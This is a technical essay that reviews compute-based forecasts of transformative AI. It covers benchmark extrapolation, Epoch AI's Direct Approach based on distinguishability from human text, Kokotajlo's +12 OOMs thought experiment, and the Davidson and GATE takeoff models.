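Extrapolating a curve can fail badly on a narrow task. For example, nobody could have predicted GPT-3's arithmetic scores from those of smaller models. OpenAI's second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, added or subtracted two-digit numbers correctly only half the time and got less than 10% on every other arithmetic test. GPT-3, with about 13 times the compute, got 100% on two-digit addition and 80% on three-digit addition.

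The scoring rule may partly explain sudden jumps in benchmark scores. An answer has to be exactly right, so a model that gets each digit of a five-digit sum right half the time would get only 3% of the sums right, and at 90% per digit it would get 59%. Steady improvement on individual digits can therefore look like a jump in the score. Researchers can often see the improvement earlier by measuring how much probability a model gives to the correct answer, although this doesn't remove every jump.

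Finnveden thought jumps like this happen because arithmetic is easy once a model has learned the method. He expected most economic value to come from doing well across a wide range of tasks, where the jumps should average out. This is plausible, but it helps little in forecasting a target like automated AI research, which could depend on a few skills that current models lack.

### The assumed curve and the link to loss

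The choice of curve matters more the further it is extrapolated. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta et al., 2022) proposed a formula that joins several power laws with smooth bends. It extrapolated best on 75% of 20 language tasks, while the next best of the four older formulas did so on 10%. But it has more constants to fit, and it can't locate a bend that has not begun in the data it is fitted to. In one experiment, performance on four-digit addition turned sharply upward at about 415 training examples, and the formula could predict the rest of the curve only with results from at least 720 examples.

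A related weakness of the sigmoid is its symmetry, which assumes that models approach full marks at the same rate as they first improve on random guessing. There is no obvious reason for the two rates to match. Finnveden had few results above 50% in 2020, so his estimate of the compute needed for nearly full marks depended heavily on this assumption.

His method also depends on loss predicting scores. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks and found a smooth, predictable relationship in only 18. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped, or fell as loss improved. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

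*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites more encouraging work in which loss closely tracks ability, even across different architectures, as long as the training data stays the same. OpenAI's eight models were all trained on the same data, but PaLM and GPT-4 were not, so their average scores could have fit the curve partly by luck.

### Test questions in the training data

A model can also score well because the benchmark questions were in its training text. OpenAI tried to remove them from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues instead rescored GPT-3 on only the questions that shared no long run of words with the training text. This meant discarding more than half the questions on a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores barely changed. The largest concern was PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, where the score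 fell by 3 percentage points. The score of a model 25 times smaller fell by a similar amount. That model had much less capacity to memorise, so the discarded questions may just have been easier.

Leaked questions raise the curve without changing its slope if they help all models equally. If larger models memorise more of them, the curve becomes too steep and the forecast too optimistic. The GPT-3 results show little sign of this. For newer models, Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence that leaks had raised scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

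### What happened to the tests

GPT-4 came close to the maximum score on some of the 2020 benchmarks with less compute than Finnveden estimated for the whole set. With only 1.8 OOMs more training compute than GPT-3, it scored 96.3% on ARC and 95.3% on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the right ending for a passage. It was further from the maximum on others, such as DROP, which combines reading with arithmetic and where it scored 80.9. Developers now mostly use other tests, so it is hard to say when the average for the full set passed 95%.

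The replacement benchmarks didn't stay useful for long either. Atlan's *LLM Benchmarks Explained*, a software vendor's guide, cites scores above 88% on MMLU for frontier models and an estimate that about 6.5% of the test's questions have errors in the answer key. If both are right, these errors account for roughly half of the remaining gap to 100%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version, Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 90.1%, according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions designed to be hard for AI.

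More pretraining compute is only one reason benchmark scores have risen. Zhang and colleagues found that the best scores at a given amount of pretraining compute stayed fairly stable over time on four of their six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro. In mathematics, those scores kept rising as developers found better ways to train models after pretraining. A curve fitted to the GPT-3 models could not have accounted for that improvement.

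### From full marks to useful work

Finnveden expected a model with full marks on the benchmarks to be easy to adapt to customer service, scheduling, routine coding and similar work, but probably not to automate most of the economy. He never claimed that it would be transformative AI. The benchmarks barely tested whether a model could make long-term plans or come up with new scientific ideas. If Cotra's horizon model is right, Finnveden's curves indicate only how large the model must be, and training it for longer tasks would multiply the compute needed. His +5 to +6 OOMs would then be the requirement for the shortest tasks.

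By 2026 models scored close to full marks on many of these tests, while people still did most paid work. This is strong evidence against treating a high score as the point at which AI becomes transformative, but it doesn't show how much more compute is needed. Some of the delay may come from slow adoption rather than limits on what models can do.

Reliability explains part of the gap. A model that gets each step of a 50-step task right 95% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, will complete the whole task correctly only about 8% of the time. Jobs also combine many skills, so a model that can do nine tenths of a job may still not replace the worker if the remaining tenth comes up every hour. Benchmark designers often keep only the questions that current models get wrong, which may not be the ones that matter at work, and this makes it harder to judge from a score how well a model would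 do a job.

A transformative system would presumably pass the older benchmarks, so the compute needed to pass them is a rough lower bound on what it would need. The bound is weak, and a benchmark that models have nearly solved can't improve it, because two models with very different abilities may both score 97%. In *RIP classic benchmarks*, Epoch AI describes tasks with no maximum score, such as mathematical problems that nobody has solved and optimisation problems where a model can keep improving on the best human result. These tasks can measure progress for longer, but there is no full score whose compute requirement we could estimate.

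## Estimating the requirement from prediction error: Epoch's Direct Approach

A model's prediction error can keep improving after its benchmark scores reach their maximum, because its loss can always get a little closer to E, the irreducible loss in the Chinchilla formula. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) asked how close the loss must get to E before an expert can no longer tell the model's writing from a person's, and how much training compute that would take. Epoch AI, where both worked, calls this the Direct Approach because it extrapolates loss itself, without relying on a comparison with the brain.

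### From imitation to evidence

If a skilled judge reads a model's output for an entire task and can't tell it from a human expert's, the model must be at least about as good at the task as the expert, since the judge would notice any weakness. Barnett and Besiroglu use chess as an example. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program from another grandmaster, and nearly every game ends sooner, the program probably plays at grandmaster level. They define a model's k-performance, or k, as the average number of moves, or tokens, the judge needs to tell it from the expert.

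For text, k depends on the loss. An ideal judge knows exactly how likely a human writer and the model each are to produce each next token, and starts at even odds. A token that the model is twice as likely as the human to produce doubles the odds that the model wrote the text. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, so the judge can add up the evidence token by token. The evidence is measured in nats, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

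Information theory splits a model's loss into two parts:

loss = entropy of human text + divergence of the model from human text.

The divergence is the average evidence per token, in nats, that a human-written text gives the judge. If the entropy of human text is the E of the Chinchilla formula, the evidence per token is the reducible loss, R:

R = A / N^α + B / D^β.

A judge who stops at 90% confidence needs odds of 9 to 1, which takes ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats. One verdict in ten will be wrong, with 2.2 nats pointing the other way, so the average at the stopping point is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2 ≈ 1.76 nats. The expected length of text is therefore

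k ≈ 1.76 / R.

For 99% confidence, the 1.76 becomes 4.5.

This derivation relies on some approximations. Because each token depends on the ones before it, Barnett and Besiroglu treat language as stationary and ergodic, roughly meaning that its statistics don't drift and that a long enough sample reveals them all. They acknowledge that real language isn't like this. The formula also uses the rate at which human-written text gives the judge evidence, although the rate for model-written text may be different.

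### A worked example

Take a budget of 6e25 FLOP, which is 2.3 OOMs more than GPT-3 and somewhat more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the best split is about 780 billion parameters and 12.8 trillion tokens. The reducible loss is then

R = 482.01 / (7.8e11)^0.3478 + 2085.43 / (1.28e13)^0.3658 ≈ 0.035 + 0.033 ≈ 0.069 nats per token,

and k is 1.76 / 0.069, or about 26 tokens. An ideal judge would usually catch this model within a sentence or two.

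The same calculation can be run backwards to find the compute needed for a scientific paper. Epoch AI assumes a paper has 8.4 pages of 500 words each, or about 5,600 tokens. For k to be that long, R has to fall to 1.76 / 5,600 ≈ 0.00031, about 220 times lower than in the example. When a developer splits compute in the best way, R is proportional to C^-0.178, so this reduction takes another 13 OOMs of compute. The total is 8e38 FLOP, or 15.4 OOMs more than GPT-3.

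Because the exponent is small, a model needs 5.6 OOMs more compute to pass as human over ten times as much text, whatever the starting length. A modest disagreement about how long the text should be therefore becomes a very large disagreement about FLOP.

### Weaker judges

Barnett and Besiroglu assume that human judges gather evidence more slowly than the ideal judge by a constant "slowdown" factor, which multiplies k. A slowdown of 50 has the same average effect as noticing only 2% of the evidence. They polled Epoch AI's staff on the size of this factor and got a median of about 53, with a 15th percentile of 10 and an 85th percentile of 290.

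The table shows the compute needed for 5,600 tokens to pass at 90% confidence, calculated from the formulas above.

| Judge | Corrected constants | OOMs over GPT-3 | Original constants | OOMs over GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 8e38 FLOP | +15.4 | 1.6e42 FLOP | +18.7 |
| 10 times slower | 2e33 FLOP | +9.8 | 5.5e35 FLOP | +12.2 |
| 53 times slower | 1.7e29 FLOP | +5.7 | 1.1e31 FLOP | +7.6 |
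| 290 times slower | 1.2e25 FLOP | +1.6 | 2e26 FLOP | +2.8 |

The median slowdown thus accounts for nearly 10 OOMs of the requirement, and the estimate of it came from a poll. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it, with rewards for speed and good calibration. The slowdown would be the length of text they needed divided by the length the ideal judge needs. Repeating the experiment with different models would show whether the slowdown really is constant.

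An older result gives a rough idea of how much slower people are than an ideal judge. Brown and colleagues asked people to tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones. When the articles were about 500 words long (some 700 tokens), people were right only 52% of the time. Given GPT-3's reducible loss of 0.19, an ideal judge would need about nine tokens to be 90% sure, so these readers were more than 75 times slower. They had no special training, though, and an expert who knew what to look for would do better.

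Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, doubts that a constant slowdown describes how people update, because judges who knew they updated too slowly could estimate their slowdown and correct for it. He thinks it more likely that people count some of the evidence for the wrong side.

He also objects to the assumption that the judge's confidence ends up close to the threshold. A model could write almost perfectly but occasionally leave an unmistakable clue, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures. Suppose one such clue, worth 10 nats, appears in every 10,000 tokens. The average is 0.001 nats per token, so the formula gives a k of about 1,760 tokens. But a judge would typically have to read around 10,000 tokens to find a clue, so the formula overestimates the compute needed. Sempere still considers the approximations reasonable and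 expects most of the uncertainty to come from whether the scaling laws continue to hold.

### The published distribution and Barnett's own

Barnett and Besiroglu published a probability distribution for the compute requirement. They took its two main inputs, the slowdown and the length of text that has to pass as human-written, from the staff poll. The median length was about 21,000 tokens, nearly four average papers, and the 80% range was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

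A rough calculation from these inputs and the original Chinchilla constants puts the median near 6e34 FLOP (+11.3 OOMs), with half of the probability between about 1e30 and 3e39. The median is close to the 1e35 or so of Cotra's combined estimate, but the agreement means little because both distributions are so wide. Barnett and Besiroglu criticise Cotra's distribution for spanning more than 20 OOMs, yet theirs is at least as wide. Their better argument is that experiments could narrow their inputs by several OOMs, and that anyone can test the method on games such as chess and Go, where we already know how much compute it took to match people.

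Besiroglu himself later helped correct the Chinchilla constants, and the corrected values lower the rough median to 3e32 FLOP (+9.0 OOMs). The research group Convergence Analysis ran Epoch AI's own code with both sets of constants for its 2024 guide to the method, *Now THIS is forecasting*, and the median fell from 1e36 to 1e34 FLOP. These figures are higher than the rough ones here, probably because the code used somewhat different inputs, but the change is about the same size.

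Barnett and Besiroglu call the result an upper bound because passing for a human is sufficient for competence but not necessary. A Go program can beat every human player with moves that no human would choose. A model that imitates researchers perfectly also has to learn their phrasing habits and typos, which don't help it do science. The upper bound is soft because it depends on the scaling law holding.

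Epoch AI thought the bound was probably no more than a few OOMs above the true requirement, provided that models of this kind remained dominant. In July 2023 it adjusted its forecasting model to give a central estimate instead of a bound. It multiplied each requirement's distance from 1e25 FLOP, in OOMs, by 5/7, a fraction it chose by judgement. This reduces 6e34 FLOP to about 1e32 FLOP. Like Cotra, it also lowered the probability of requirements near or below the size of existing training runs, which had by then reached about 1e25 FLOP.

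Barnett's personal estimate in 2023 was also centred near 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, or +8.5 OOMs over GPT-3. Its standard deviation was about 3 OOMs, which puts about two thirds of his probability between 1e29 and 1e35. He had lowered the original distribution by a few OOMs because it described an upper bound. His estimate isn't directly comparable with Cotra's, which assumes 2020 algorithms. Barnett guessed that algorithms had become about twice as efficient between 2022 and 2023. If they had improved at that pace since 2020, his central figure would be about 8e32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or +9.4 OOMs.

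The last published version of Epoch AI's model combined the adjusted requirement with trends in spending, chips and algorithms, and gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI. Barnett's own median in 2023 was 20 to 30 years away, because he allowed for regulation, other delays and the chance that the model was wrong.

### Where does the loss level off?

The method works only if E is the true entropy of human text. A fitted curve can't establish that, because it only estimates the value that the loss of one family of models is approaching. Some of the text's apparent unpredictability may come from the models' limitations.

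The result is very sensitive to small errors in E. For 5,600 tokens to get past a judge with a slowdown of 53, the evidence has to be below 0.017 nats per token. The standard error on E in the corrected fit is 0.03 nats, and the original and corrected values differ by 0.12 nats. If the loss of these models leveled off 0.03 nats above the true entropy, an ideal judge would catch even the largest models after about 59 tokens, and the human judge would catch them after about 3,100. No amount of compute would then get a whole paper past the human judge, so the method would give no upper bound.

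Barnett replied that E should equal the entropy of text for a sufficiently flexible class of models. He conceded that real models probably aren't flexible enough, for instance because they can look back over only a limited amount of text. This seems to me the most serious technical problem with the method, since fitting the curve more carefully can't fully solve it.

The extrapolation also goes far beyond the data. DeepMind's largest run in the Chinchilla study used less than 6e23 FLOP, so even the middle human-judge row in the table, at 1.7e29 FLOP, is about 5.5 OOMs larger. A run of that size would need about 610 trillion tokens, twice Epoch AI's central estimate for the world's public text. Sempere points out that a formula with so many adjustable constants can fit past data without predicting the future correctly. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas also found, in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling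 Law Estimation*, that researchers had done little work on how best to fit such laws.

Better architectures could also change the exponent. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, a 2026 blog post, gives C^−0.5 as its most optimistic guess for how loss might then scale with compute. If reducible loss fell that fast, passing as human over ten times as much text would take 2 OOMs more compute instead of 5.6.

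A law like this also applies only to the kind of data the models trained on, as *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) explains, and DeepMind fitted this one to a broad mixture dominated by web pages and books. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) found smooth improvement with scale for images, video and mathematical problems as well as text, so a similar curve may hold for scientific papers, but with different constants. Barnett agreed that he needed data on scientific text and said he had none.

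### Does a convincing paper require a competent scientist?

A 5,600-token paper leaves out most of the notes, code and failed attempts behind it. If a model had to pass for a scientist over a million tokens of such material, the requirement would rise by another 12.6 orders of magnitude. Some readers also objected that an important paper contains something no earlier paper did, so a model could learn to imitate the existing literature without learning to add to it. Others pointed out that scientists have to run experiments, because reading can't supply measurements nobody has made.

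Barnett answered that he was trying to estimate how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long stretches of text, and that the paper was a stand-in for that ability. Language models already wrote poems that were not in their training data, which he took as a sign that they learn some of the skill behind the text. He accepted that science takes more than good thinking, and that a model which reasons as well as a person might not transform the economy immediately.

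The allowance for weak judges makes this problem worse. At 0.017 nats per token, a 5,600-token paper contains about 93 nats of evidence, enough to make an ideal judge practically certain that a model wrote it. If that evidence is spread over word choice and punctuation, it reveals little about the quality of the science. If most of it is concentrated in the few dozen tokens on which the argument depends, the paper may be fluent but wrong. A constant slowdown applies equally to both cases, although a good referee would ignore the punctuation and catch the bad argument.

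Oddly, it also makes transformative AI look easier to build when the judges are worse. In the bottom row of the table, 1.2e25 FLOP is enough, which is less than a third of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Fooling such a judge for the length of a paper would be poor evidence of scientific ability. The low estimates in the distribution are therefore less credible as upper bounds than the high ones, which assume judges who are hard to fool.

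Like Finnveden, Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* predicts that average ability over many tasks will improve smoothly with scale. But each step from compute to ability adds error. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that they could extrapolate benchmark accuracy better directly from the training budget than through an intermediate measure, because errors compound across the two stages. The Direct Approach goes from compute to loss, from loss to length of text, and from length to competence, and nobody has tested the last step at the scale where it matters.

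### Training by reward instead of imitation

In 2023, a reader told Barnett that imitating people seemed a very inefficient way to build a powerful system and that developers would switch to something better. The reader guessed about 4 OOMs more compute than GPT-4. Barnett replied that the published distribution wasn't his overall view, and gave the lower personal estimate described above.

Reinforcement learning has since provided clear examples of ability without imitation. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 trained by reward on problems with checkable answers, became good at mathematics while mixing languages in its written reasoning. A judge could have distinguished it from a human mathematician within a few lines. This is consistent with the Direct Approach, which allows for routes to the same ability that need less compute, but it makes the bound less useful. Forecasters want to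 know how far the true requirement lies below the bound, and they can't work that out from loss on human text.

Imitation still matters because R1-Zero, like R1, was built on a model trained to predict text. Human text also remains a main source of training data for work that a computer can't check, such as choosing a research question.

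## Judging what a given multiple of GPT-3 could do

Forecasters can also start from a fixed amount of compute and ask what people could build with it. The answer is a judgement, but a useful check on a distribution like Cotra's. For example, someone who feels nearly sure that 1e35 FLOP would be enough should have a median below 1e35.

### A hundred or a thousand times GPT-3

Soon after the GPT-3 paper, Andy Jones argued in *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) that companies could already afford models a hundred times larger. He put GPT-3's cost at about $5 million for compute and perhaps $10 million for labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending around $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital investment. Jones worried about an "overhang", in which people have long had the means to build transformative AI without realising it, so the first attempt produces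 a system far more capable than anyone expected.

He worried more about hardware than data. Connecting 500,000 chips is much harder than connecting 500. If several companies scaled up a hundredfold at once, they could use up Nvidia's supply, since GPT-3 alone needed chips worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres. He thought a thousandfold increase in compute would need 10 trillion tokens of data, and the world's 130 million books hold more than that.

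Jones was right that companies could afford the increase, but he expected the larger projects within months, which was too early. GPT-4, which used about 60 times GPT-3's compute by Epoch AI's estimate, came out almost three years after GPT-3. Llama 3.1 405B reached 120 times in 2024.

His argument is mostly about money and only a little about ability. He thought it plausible that a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would be obviously better than people at a wide range of economic activities, but he gave no probability. A thousandfold increase is +3 OOMs, slightly below the lowest of Cotra's six estimates. If the model fell short, he expected progress to slow to the pace at which chips improve.

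### A trillion times GPT-3

Daniel Kokotajlo chose a far larger multiple. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), he imagines that every computer becomes a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match, and asks what researchers would have built by the end of 2020 using the ideas of those years. Projects that actually used about 1e23 FLOP, such as AlphaStar and GPT-3, would have had 1e35, which is 11.5 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3's exact figure. He sketches five possible projects.

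The first, OmegaStar, is AlphaStar with a network 7 OOMs larger, about the size of a human brain. Multiplying AlphaStar's training compute by the same factor gives 1e30 FLOP for StarCraft. Kokotajlo then adds the 30,000 games on Steam, an online store, with as much practice on each as AlphaStar had on StarCraft:

30,000 × 1e30 = 3e34 FLOP.

Kokotajlo rounds this down to 1e34 and spends some of the remaining budget on predicting text, images and video. In his calculation, the larger network gets no more practice per game than AlphaStar had. He argues that this is enough to match AlphaStar, because larger networks learn from less experience. But if data had to grow as P^0.8, as in Cotra's formula, StarCraft alone would take 4e35 FLOP, four times the whole budget.

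The second project, Amp(GPT-7), starts with a 1e17-parameter model trained on 1e17 tokens of text, audio and video. By the 6ND rule this takes 6e34 FLOP, although Kokotajlo gives 1e34. People then write a library of small programs that each call the model for one step of a task, such as splitting up a question or checking a claim, and combine them into "bureaucracies" that can handle long tasks. Kokotajlo would run 50,000 bureaucracies for 100 million calls each, keep the best ones, and repeat this for 50,000 generations.

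That comes to 2.5e17 calls. A model of this size needs about 2e17 FLOP to process one token, so at one token per call the search takes 5e34 FLOP and the whole project takes 1.1e35. But a call that reads a paragraph and writes an answer would use hundreds of tokens, so the search would have to be hundreds of times smaller to fit the budget.

The other three are:

- Crystal Nights, which reruns evolution in a simulated world. Cotra's figure for evolution is 1e41 FLOP, so this search would have to be a million times more efficient. Kokotajlo suggests starting with large-brained land animals, making big brains cheap to grow, and breeding for the ability to solve puzzles.
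- Neuromorph, which imitates a scanned human brain in detail. Simulating every neuron takes about 1e17 FLOP/s, and Kokotajlo allows 1e25 FLOP for a simulated year. The budget then covers 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains.
- Skunkworks, which gives engineers simulations with a million times more compute and tests 1,000 variants of each design over 1,000 generations. Kokotajlo was not sure that this one would be a big deal.

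He gave a 90% probability that at least one of the five would produce something transformative. His own reasoning led him to 99%, but he lowered it to allow for unknown unknowns and for the views of people who disagreed. He could name only one specific way all five could fail: transformative AI might depend on a special mental structure that only a blind search even larger than Crystal Nights could find.

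A reviewer objected that the sketches describe inputs and leave readers to imagine the results. For example, someone could have used GPT-3's training budget to run a small version of the bureaucracy search, with 10,000 calls per run and 1,600 candidates over 1,600 generations. Nobody knows whether that is too few, or whether 50,000 would be enough, because nothing shows how the numbers relate to an outcome. Kokotajlo agreed that he could have argued more for the results. He had left this out for lack of space and because he was wary of publishing a convincing recipe. He added that he could have made much the same point with 6 orders of magnitude, but not with 3.

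The objection also weakens the 90% estimate, because the five projects' chances of success are probably not independent. OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) would probably both fail if the neural networks of 2020 lacked something essential. Crystal Nights and Neuromorph might find what was missing, but nobody knows how large a search that would take.

The idea of bureaucracies has held up. Coding agents now call tools, store notes for later steps and pass parts of a task to other copies of the model. They do this with far less training compute than Kokotajlo budgeted. Training Kimi K2, for example, took about 10 orders of magnitude less.

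### What the judgement does to Cotra's distribution

Cotra's combined median is about 1e35 FLOP, so her answer to Kokotajlo's question is in effect 50%. Anyone who answers 80% or 90% has to move probability from above 1e35 to below it. The table does this by scaling up the part of her distribution below 1e35 without changing its shape, which is the simplest way. It uses the same rough assumptions as the earlier calculation of her median.

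| Probability that 1e35 FLOP is enough | Median requirement | OOMs over GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (Cotra) | 1e35 FLOP | +11.5 |
| 80% | 4e32 FLOP | +9.1 |
| 90% (Kokotajlo) | 1.4e32 FLOP | +8.6 |

Kokotajlo estimates that an answer of 80% brings the median date for transformative AI forward by about ten years, to around 2040. Raising the answer to 90% lowers the compute requirement by only another half an order of magnitude.

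Even if we were certain that 1e35 FLOP is enough, the median would fall only to about 6e31 FLOP, assuming the distribution below 1e35 keeps its shape. Kokotajlo's median in 2021 was 3e29 FLOP, or +6 OOMs. So he must also have disagreed with Cotra about how likely different requirements below 1e35 are, which the thought experiment doesn't address.

### Davidson's requirement and automation gap

Economic models of AI need a compute requirement as an input. Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, assumes that with 2020 algorithms, training AI that can do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional would take 1e36 FLOP (+12.5 OOMs). He assumes 1e32 FLOP (+8.5 OOMs) for AI that can do 20% of these tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. A task counts only if organisations could profitably adapt their work to hand it to AI, and could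 do so within a year if they made it a priority.

Davidson derived the 1e36 figure from Cotra's distribution, so it is not independent evidence. He added one order of magnitude because doing every cognitive task is a higher bar than being transformative. He also cut the probability that the requirement exceeds her evolution estimate from 10% to 4%.

The gap of 4 OOMs between 20% and 100% is his own estimate, and he considered anything from 1 to 8 plausible. He drew on several kinds of evidence:

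- Existing AI sets an upper limit. Davidson thought that a model with 1e27 effective FLOP, 300 times the largest at the time, still couldn't do 20% of cognitive tasks. If full automation takes 1e36, the gap is then less than 9 OOMs.
- GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2. He guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests 5 OOMs.
- Among people, a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 more IQ points. Extrapolated "heroically", as he puts it, a brain ten times larger would add 120 points. A model ten times larger needs about a hundred times the training compute, which suggests 2 OOMs.
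- If feedback within seconds is enough to learn the first 20% of tasks but the rest need feedback over months, the gap is more than 5 OOMs.

Davidson also thought it was hard to automate only part of a job, because jobs are set up for one person who knows the whole context. By the time AI can take over a fifth of the work without a long reorganisation, it may be close to being able to take over all of it. His shorter post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, gives the best argument for a wide gap between these two points. Machines may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, using methods that are far from able to automate the rest. The comparison with IQ leaves out this possibility because it treats intelligence as a single scale.

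At each time step, the model multiplies spending, FLOP per dollar and the quality of algorithms to get the effective compute of the largest training run, then converts this into the share of tasks that AI can do. It adds the AI's work to the research that improves chips and algorithms, which speeds up progress. Crossing the 4 orders of magnitude takes about 12 years without AI's help and 5 years with it.

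Davidson compared the resulting dates with those from Cotra's model for three different requirements.

| Requirement with 2020 algorithms | OOMs over GPT-3 | Gap | Transformative AI in Cotra's model | Full automation of cognitive tasks in Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e33 FLOP | +9.5 | 3 OOMs | 2043 | 2038 |
| 1e36 FLOP | +12.5 | 4 OOMs | 2050 | 2044 |
| 1e39 FLOP | +15.5 | 6 OOMs | 2062 | 2050 |

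In his model, raising the compute requirement for full automation a millionfold delays it by only 12 years. One reason is that the requirement for AI that can do 20% of tasks rises by only 3 OOMs instead of 6, from 1e30 FLOP in the first row to 1e33 in the last. Useful AI therefore still arrives fairly early and speeds up the remaining research.

Davidson also ran the model 10,000 times with randomly chosen inputs. With his adjusted version of Cotra's distribution, the median date for full automation was 2043. With a distribution centred on 1e31 FLOP, it was about 2034, and the median time from 20% to 100% automation fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. Each order of magnitude therefore moves the date by about two years. The dates vary much more within each set of runs. With the first distribution, a tenth of the runs reached full automation before 2030, and at least a tenth had not reached it by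 2100.

All these dates assume that some amount of compute would have been enough with 2020 algorithms. The model has no separate input for data or training environments and no delay between building AI and using it. Davidson assumed that algorithms double in efficiency only every 2.5 years, which is slower than most measurements he knew of. He estimated that assuming faster progress would make the dates two to five years earlier.

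### The compute setting in GATE

Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), also converts effective compute into a share of automated tasks, and lets users set how much is required for full automation. The main difference from Davidson's model is that Davidson assumes growth rates for spending, whereas GATE calculates how much a society should invest in AI if it wants to consume as much as possible over time. In an optional extension, investors are unsure how much compute automation will take and revise their beliefs as results come in.

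This gives people in the model a strong reason to spend heavily before AI earns much. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* reports that investment in compute could exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times its 2025 level. It also reports that the world could supply enough effective compute to automate most tasks even if research on chips and algorithms brought only modest returns.

A fiftyfold increase in spending is only 1.7 OOMs, though. If the true requirement were 4 OOMs above the value a user had chosen, that increase would cover less than half of the difference. Better chips and algorithms would have to make up the rest, so the date would still depend heavily on the chosen value.

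Epoch AI presents GATE's results as conditional forecasts, not as its own predictions, and considers the numbers much less reliable than the general pattern. Like Davidson's model, GATE leaves out the supply of data.

### Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil

Ege Erdil, who started the GATE project, had already expressed doubts about models of this kind. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 written discussion, he, Cotra and Kokotajlo compared their forecasts for when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

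Kokotajlo and Cotra disagreed partly about how much compute is required. His distribution was centred a few OOMs below hers, because he had lost confidence in the comparison with the brain and expected training to need few long tasks. He suggested 100 trillion data points in which the model predicts the next moment, plus at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds each. If each prediction takes one subjective second, the predictions total 1e14 seconds and the long tasks at most double the training compute. The average horizon is then at most about two seconds. Cotra's medium-horizon estimate uses an average of 8.8 hours, so training takes about 4 OOMs more compute.

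By 2023 Cotra mostly agreed with Kokotajlo on both points, and they had come close to naming the same number. Kokotajlo did not believe that GPT-4 was 4 OOMs and ten years away from a system that could do an OpenAI engineer's remote work at ten times the speed. Cotra thought that sounded roughly right. By Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, 4 OOMs more would be 2e29 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, or 5.8 OOMs more than GPT-3.

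A small difference in FLOP had a large effect on the dates Kokotajlo and Cotra predicted, because companies could scale up quickly for a few years by buying more existing chips, but would then have to wait for new factories and data centres. Kokotajlo thought AI would more likely than not reach the target during the fast period, while Cotra gave this about a 25% chance.

Erdil's date was much later mainly because he doubted compute-based models, and had little to do with the compute requirement itself. He expected training runs of 1e28 to 1e30 FLOP (+4.5 to +6.5 OOMs) within 5 to 10 years, and doubted that even 1e30 would produce AI that could replace people at most tasks. But he said that if he fully accepted a compute-based model, his forecast would more or less match Cotra's. He gave only a 50% chance that a model like Davidson's captures most of what matters. If it doesn't, he saw no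 other clear route to such AI and expected it to take far longer.

Of the missing skills, transfer concerned him most: the ability to use what one has learned in very different situations. Cotra's example was that human brains evolved for hunting on the savannah and can also run companies. She too doubted that AI would soon manage anything similar. As in 2022, she thought AI trained directly for AI research could do without transfer, but that training it this way would take more compute and engineering work than Kokotajlo expected. Erdil said he would shift substantially towards shorter timelines if an AI trained on other kinds of video games became decent at a first-person shooter after about an hour of play.

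Deployment mattered less because the question was when AI could do the jobs, not when employers would let it. Still, Cotra took the delay in useful products from language models as a sign that making AI reliable takes a long time. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies could use new systems internally long before the public could. He added about three years to his forecast for unexpected problems, while Erdil preferred to multiply the whole forecast by some factor. Data shortages hardly came up.

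Kokotajlo also sketched a fast scenario, and each of them said how likely they would think AGI by 2027 was after seeing each stage happen.

| Stage of the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better model than GPT-4 that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Late 2024: a popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
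| Early 2025: a larger model that plays some games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Late 2025: agents that millions of people treat as co-workers | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does nearly all the AI research at its own company | 95% | 87% | 95% |

The agreement in the last row is partly due to a misunderstanding. Erdil took the row to mean that AI could run the entire company. He said that if AI automated only the research, he would be far below 95% and might hardly change his mind. Cotra still expected automated research to bring the rest fairly soon.

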